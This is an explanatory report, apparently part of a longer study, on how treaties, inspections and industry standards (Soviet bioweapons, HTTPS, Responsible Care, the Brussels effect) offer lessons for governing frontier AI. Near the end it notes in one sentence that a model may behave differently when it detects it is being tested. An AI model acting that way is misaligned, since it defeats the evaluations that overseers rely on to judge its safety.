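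In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian medicine, but their hosts denied any violation. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the biological weapons treaty took effect.

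| Violation | How others could check | What exposed it | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | Inspections and laboratory analysis | Samples | Months after inspections began |
| CFC-11 in eastern China | Air measurements in nearby countries | Rising emissions | About 5 years |
| Iraq's secret enrichment | Inspections of declared sites | Defeat in war | About 9 years |
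| Soviet biological weapons | No inspections | A defector | 14 years after the treaty took effect |

Inspections of declared sites might not have exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. The 1991 visits were inconclusive even though the visitors knew what to look for, and a vaccine factory needs much the same fermenters as a weapons factory. A secret AI project would be similarly hard to tell from an ordinary one, so protecting employees who report violations may be as valuable as inspections.

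The United States complied with the BWC, but President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. Another large member ignored the treaty. A count of the BWC's many members would have missed both facts. The remaining protection was also weaker than under the NPT, because a contagious pathogen from a single programme could have spread to every country that complied.

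### What 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) carried out the largest statistical review of whether treaties work. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, the study's leader describes a ten-year project that searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Only about 82 of them gave enough detail to combine, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* The team published its planned comparisons in advance (*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*), which makes it less likely that it picked them to suit the results.

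The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to torture, so the team converted each result to a common scale, the Z-statistic. This is normally

z = b/s

where b is the estimated effect and s is its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The team then pooled the results by subject and tested whether features of a treaty's design went with better results. One weakness of this scale is that z depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Four times as much data roughly halves s, so the same effect gets twice the score.

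According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some may have done harm. For example, the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, whereas the main postwar trade agreement was associated with less.

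Outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design choice that showed promise. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results, which is discouraging for AI agreements that rely on disclosure alone, such as the shared incident alerts in the Paris Call. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

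North Korea fits the finding about enforcement, since oversight worked but nobody could make it comply. But the averages combine successful and failed treaties on the same subject, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied some treaties too little to judge. Governments may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case that intention, rather than the penalties, would explain why they comply.

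### Do states comply because treaties ask little?

In 1993 Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty promises. When they don't, the usual reasons are that the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or skill to comply, or the necessary changes take time. On this view, sanctions should play little part, and the sensible responses are clearer rules, open reporting and practical help, such as the Montreal Protocol's payments to poorer members.

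George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that a good compliance record may mean only that treaties require little. They defined the *depth* of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Members can gain more by cheating on a deep treaty, so it needs stronger punishment.

A short calculation, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a state gains G by cheating once, after which the others punish it for T years at a cost to it of 1 a year. If it values each year at 90% of the year before, it complies when

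G ≤ 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵀ

| Gain from cheating | Years of punishment needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 11 |
| 9 or more | No length is enough |

The calculation also assumes that the others can still punish the cheater afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that this may be false for advanced AI, because a single violation might make the cheater too powerful to punish. An AI treaty would then have to prevent the violation, or detect it early enough to stop it.

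The weapons treaties support Downs and his colleagues more than the Chayeses. The Soviet Union understood the text and had the capacity to comply, but it spent enormous sums on cheating. Most NPT members have complied without punishment, but many never wanted a bomb. The Chayeses' explanation fits many environmental and technical treaties better, because governments often miss targets they would like to meet. An AI treaty might need both help for countries that can't afford inspectors or secure data centres and penalties for the few that could gain from racing.

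Measuring a treaty's effect is difficult because states choose whether to join. A treaty that changes nobody's behaviour can still look extremely effective if states that would never build a bomb are more likely to join. Suppose 80 of 100 states would never build a bomb and the other 20 certainly would. If 78 of the 80 peaceful states and 8 of the other 20 join, then 8 of the 86 members (9%) build a bomb, compared with 12 of the 14 non-members (86%).

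Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. If many such governments join, members will have worse records than non-members even if the treaty does no harm.

Researchers can try to correct for this by modelling who joins. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions mostly kept it. Jana von Stein reanalysed this finding in 2005 and concluded that much of the rule's apparent effect came from which governments had accepted it. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result for the NPT held after a similar correction, so it is stronger evidence than a simple comparison. But such corrections can only use what researchers can observe or model, and governments often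 keep their true intentions secret.

### Weapons without a substitute

A treaty to slow frontier AI would have to bind the United States and China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers no precedent for that because it mainly restricts weaker states. Emery-Xu and colleagues searched arms control treaties since 1868 for a precedent and found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

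They consider three apparent exceptions:

- The BWC banned weapons that could harm the user's own side, and nuclear weapons were a better substitute. British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned the deployment of nuclear weapons in orbit but not their development, and the superpowers had largely lost interest in the idea.
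- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not yet work well. The United States withdrew in 2002, after they had begun to look more practical.

Three other treaties from their list are harder tests:

| Treaty | What major powers gave up | What they kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Most new battleships for ten years | Existing battleships, cruisers, submarines | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
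| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Shorter- and longer-range missiles, and those on ships and aircraft | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Members finished destroying their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes, in 2023 |

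Inspectors entered major powers under both the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that their list contains no precedent for verified limits on major powers. Their narrower claim still holds, because in both cases the powers had other weapons that could serve most of the same purposes.

The Washington treaty is the best counterexample. Battleships were the main measure of naval strength in 1922, and the treaty limited their size and number. But it kept the five signatories' fleets in fixed proportions and did not stop them from designing better ships or building more cruisers. It had no inspections and lasted only until the end of 1936.

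The claim is difficult to disprove because almost any weapon has a partial substitute that historians can point to after the treaty is signed. A fairer test is whether the governments thought at the time that they were giving up something irreplaceable. By that test, the INF Treaty is a fairly weak counterexample, because both sides knew their other missiles could reach many of the same targets.

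Major powers may accept limits on a weapon that has no substitute once they have enough of it. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and the United States and Russia have since eliminated most of theirs, partly through treaties. Nothing can replace a nuclear weapon, but a state that can already survive an attack and destroy its attacker gains little from another thousand.

Amodei's comparison between slower AI progress and Cold War missile limits depends on there being a level of AI beyond which further progress adds little to a country's security. If both countries could reach that level, they could stop there with little to lose. If every improvement brought a further advantage, neither would have enough, and the missile treaties would be a poor guide. Inspection would also harm the inspected country more than it does with missiles. Missiles are just as useful after they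 are counted, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an opponent knows how it works.

They do see a reason to negotiate early. Companies still do most frontier AI research, and governments may accept limits on companies more easily than on their own armed forces.

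## Technical and industry standards

Companies sometimes follow a common rule worldwide even when no treaty requires it. Shipping containers come in the same few sizes everywhere because few ports could handle the cargo of a company that used its own size. Safety standards spread less easily, since a company that ignores one may lose nothing itself.

Engineers have recommended two internet security measures, HTTPS encryption and source-address validation, for many years. HTTPS protects the site that adopts it and its visitors, and nearly all web browsing now uses it. Source-address validation stops a network's users from forging addresses and mainly protects other networks. It hardly spread between 2006 and 2019.

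### How HTTPS reached almost every page

HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. A site gets a certificate from a certification authority, an organisation that confirms who controls the site's address. The visitor's browser checks the certificate, then the browser and the site agree on a secret key and encrypt what they send. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) explains that this prevents people who control the network in between from reading the page, altering it or impersonating the site.

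A site benefits from HTTPS whether or not other sites use it, but for a long time this was not enough to make HTTPS the norm. Netscape introduced it in 1994, and two decades later most pages still loaded without it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of the pages Chrome users loaded in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, and that the share has barely changed since.

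Felt and colleagues describe several efforts that helped to speed up adoption:

- Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certification authority, began giving certificates away and automating their installation. It had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017.
- Google started to favour HTTPS sites very slightly in its search results.
- In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn people against typing passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages.
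- The White House required HTTPS on federal websites.

These efforts overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The federal requirement offers the best comparison, because private sites faced the same browsers and certificate prices without a mandate. 18F (2017), a technology office inside the US government, found that the share of federal sites using HTTPS rose from a clear minority to a clear majority and overtook the private sector's share.

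Most web browsing moved to HTTPS well before most websites did. In February 2017, half of the top websites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller ones didn't support HTTPS at all. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) explain that a minority of popular sites accounted for most of the protected page views. Counting sites would have understated how much browsing was protected. Counting AI developers can similarly misstate how much capability an agreement covers.

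The few per cent of pages that remain unencrypted still matter, because an attacker needs only one. If one page in 50 is unencrypted, somebody who opens 100 pages at random has an 87% chance of opening at least one unencrypted page (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Many of these pages belong to home routers and office networks, for which certificates are hard to get. Other sites could switch to encryption fairly easily, but their owners had never given it much attention.

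Google has responded with more pressure. Chrome now asks all users for permission before it opens an insecure connection to a public site, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) sets a deadline of 15 March 2027 for replacing certificates that depend on one common type of signing key. After that date, visitors to sites that still use them will see a full-page warning. Chrome has about two-thirds of the world's browser use, so few site owners can ignore it, and the browser market is in effect a chokepoint for web security.

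### Why forged addresses persist

Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, but the sending computer fills in that address and can enter a false one. An attacker can send small requests to thousands of servers with a victim's address as the sender. The servers send their much larger replies to the victim, and the flood can knock a website offline. If each 60-byte request produces a 3,000-byte reply, the attacker multiplies its traffic by 50.

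Source-address validation blocks packets with forged source addresses at the network that sends them. A network operator knows which addresses belong to its customers, so its routers can discard outgoing packets that carry any other address. The operator still receives forged packets from other networks. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) write in *SAVing the Internet* that the operator bears the cost while the rest of the internet benefits.

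In *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (2019), Luckie, Beverly and colleagues measured how widely networks filter packets with forged addresses. Volunteers run a program that sends such packets to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, no network along the way has filtered them.

| Tested without address translation in between | One week in May 2006 | Year to August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
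| Blocks of addresses that let forged packets out | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| Networks that let forged packets out | 20.4% | 30.5% |

The volunteers are not a random sample, and repeated tests of a network are more likely to find a gap, which may partly explain the rise in the second row. Luckie and colleagues conclude that adoption had not generally improved. Attackers can also choose to operate from networks with gaps, and about 1,600 of the 5,178 networks tested between 2016 and 2019 had at least one. Source-address validation therefore needs almost every operator to comply, although this is an inference from how the attack works.

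The difference in private benefit explains much of the contrast with HTTPS, but not all of it, because some operators evidently neglect even protection that would benefit them. Operators can also filter incoming packets with source addresses forged to look internal. This protects the operator's own network, yet 67% of networks had a gap in their incoming filters, more than twice the share with a gap in their outgoing filters.

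Part of the reason is that Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic, while address filters need regular maintenance and a mistake can cut off a paying customer. Luckie and colleagues cite a survey of 84 operators that confirmed a lack of the necessary knowledge and time.

Large firms also find it harder to pressure network operators than websites. Chrome can detect on every visit whether a site uses HTTPS, but checking whether a network filters its outgoing packets usually requires a tester inside that network. The victim of an attack sees only the forged addresses, so it can't easily tell which operator is responsible.

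Luckie and colleagues tried to persuade operators directly by sending 1,877 private notifications, which had no measurable effect on outgoing filters. In April 2018 they began naming careless networks on operators' mailing lists, and the repairs they detected doubled from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. Even so, they found almost 13 times as many unrepaired blocks of addresses as repaired ones.

Voluntary pledges did no better than private notifications. By August 2019, 159 organisations had promised to validate addresses under MANRS, an industry scheme. Tests that members probably ran on their own networks found gaps in 11% of those networks. Tests more likely to come from visitors found gaps in 25%, slightly above the 22% for networks in general.

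Luckie and colleagues think the only likely way to reach the remaining operators is for equipment makers to turn validation on by default. This would help with both cost and incentives, because operators would have to make an effort to remove the protection. It would also require action from a small number of manufacturers instead of tens of thousands of networks.

### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

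The chemical industry set its own standard to protect a reputation that its companies shared. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

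Responsible Care had six codes containing over 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. The code on waste required "ongoing reduction" without specifying an amount. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether such a programme could work. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants. American law requires plants to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers could compare members with non-members. They gave each plant a total

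E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₄₆e₂₄₆

where e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and w is a weight for its toxicity. One pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest.

Plants pollute more if they are large or make certain products. King and Lenox therefore predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They then compared how quickly members' and non-members' scores improved, allowing for other differences between the firms. A negative number in the table means members improved more slowly. One unit is roughly a standard deviation among similar plants.

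| Comparison | Members' yearly improvement, relative to non-members | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Between firms | −0.045 | Yes |
| Between plants | −0.021 | Yes |
| Within the same firm over time | −0.070 | No |
| Within the same plant over time | −0.009 | No |

The last two rows are imprecise because they depend on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are fairly confident that membership did not speed up improvement, but less sure that it slowed improvement. They also found that firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join, perhaps because membership helped shield them from scrutiny.

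The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After Responsible Care began, non-members' average rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while members' rose by less than two. The programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more completely, which would have made them look worse.

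Responsible Care seems to have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants had 0.7 to 3.0 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year than comparable non-members' plants, depending on the method of estimation, but released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution. Companies had more reason to follow the parts of the programme that protected themselves, since an explosion damages a company's own plant while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours.

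### What outside certification added

The association made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they give little support to the hope that auditors would fix the programme.

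One possible reason is that the auditors examine a company's management system, so a plant can pass without reducing its pollution. The association now reports that nearly 1,200 of its members' plants undergo outside audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) also reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but it doesn't compare members with non-members, so we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the programme.

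The evidence on ISO 14001, an environmental standard introduced in 1996, is more favourable. A company that adopts it must set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them, keep records and correct failures, and an outside auditor certifies the result. Like Responsible Care, it sets no limit on emissions. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their air pollution more than uncertified ones. The result held after they accounted for each facility's past record and its decision to seek certification.

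Buyers helped spread ISO 14001. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified, and by 2022 companies worldwide held over half a million certificates. But a supplier that wants only the certificate may do the minimum. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) found that facilities that implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental results than those that implemented it superficially.

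Both programmes used outside auditors, so certification alone can't explain why ISO 14001 did better. Plants that chose ISO 14001 may have been more willing to change than plants whose owners had to accept certification to stay in a trade association. Statistical methods can correct for only some of this difference.

The nuclear industry had a stronger programme. American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and King and Lenox cite research that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. It also dealt with fewer companies, which competed less. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* similarly reports that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks and to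 rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

### The Brussels effect

A government can sometimes spread a standard abroad by imposing it at home. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012, because companies often apply the European Union's rules to their business in other countries. The EU's market is too valuable for most of them to leave, and following an EU rule in other countries as well can cost less than keeping a separate version of a product for the EU.

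Researchers disagree about whether this will happen with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. Sceptics argue that the EU's privacy law made companies rebuild the systems that stored and processed their data, so keeping a weaker system for other countries made little sense. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the extra documents, which makes m small. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that adapting a model for each market is expensive.

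Each argument seems right about some rules. A developer can easily send a risk report to European regulators alone, but if it trains a model to be safer, customers in every country get the safer model. A company can also avoid a rule by withholding a product from the market where the rule applies. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

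The Brussels effect can also work through governments that copy EU law. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They recorded each provision on four subjects: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. By 30 July 2026 many governments had addressed the same subjects, but few had imposed firm duties:

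| What Schwab and colleagues found | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions on at least three of the four subjects | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions on all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision on each | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU that require model developers by law to evaluate their models | None |

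Most of the institutions responsible for these rules already regulated something else. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on their findings. The prohibitions cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement usually must wait until somebody causes harm.

This is weak support for a Brussels effect among governments. They have adopted much of the vocabulary of AI regulation without its legal force, and some of that vocabulary may come from international bodies rather than Brussels. This could change, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers.

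A survey of laws can't show whether companies apply EU rules elsewhere, and this may matter more. If developers make their models safer for the European market and sell the same models everywhere, the other nineteen jurisdictions are protected without needing an equivalent law. But this protection depends on the EU enforcing its rules. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

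### What predicts adoption

| Standard | Benefit to the adopter | Outside pressure | Outside checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | High | Browser warnings, search ranking, federal mandate | Automatic, on each visit | 95–99% of pages in Chrome |
| Validation of outgoing addresses | Very low | Public naming | Occasional tests by volunteers | No general improvement, 2006–2019 |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Shared reputation | Weak | None required | Pollution fell no faster than at non-members |
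| Responsible Care from 2005 | Shared reputation | Loss of membership | Audits of management systems | No detectable further improvement |
| ISO 14001 | Access to some buyers | Buyers' requirements | Audits of management systems | Larger pollution cuts in one big study |

A standard spreads more easily when it benefits its adopters, but most of the web adopted HTTPS only after certificates became cheap and browser makers applied pressure. There are too few cases to rank these influences, which are also hard to separate. Still, standards have had the weakest results when they mainly protect people other than the adopters and there is no real penalty for ignoring them.

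Outside checks seem to work best when they measure the protection itself. A browser tests the actual connection, whereas a Responsible Care auditor examines procedures that may or may not reduce pollution. Auditors under the White House Accord will also examine controls rather than models. Direct tests of a model's behaviour more closely resemble a browser's test, although a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

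Alignment methods with a low alignment tax fit the HTTPS pattern fairly well, because customers want reliable models and notice some of the failures. Large customers, insurers and cloud companies could add pressure by refusing models that fail a common test. The security of model weights fits less well, because buyers can't easily judge how carefully a company guards its weights, and much of the harm from a theft falls on people who are not the company's customers. This measure therefore probably needs inspectors and penalties.
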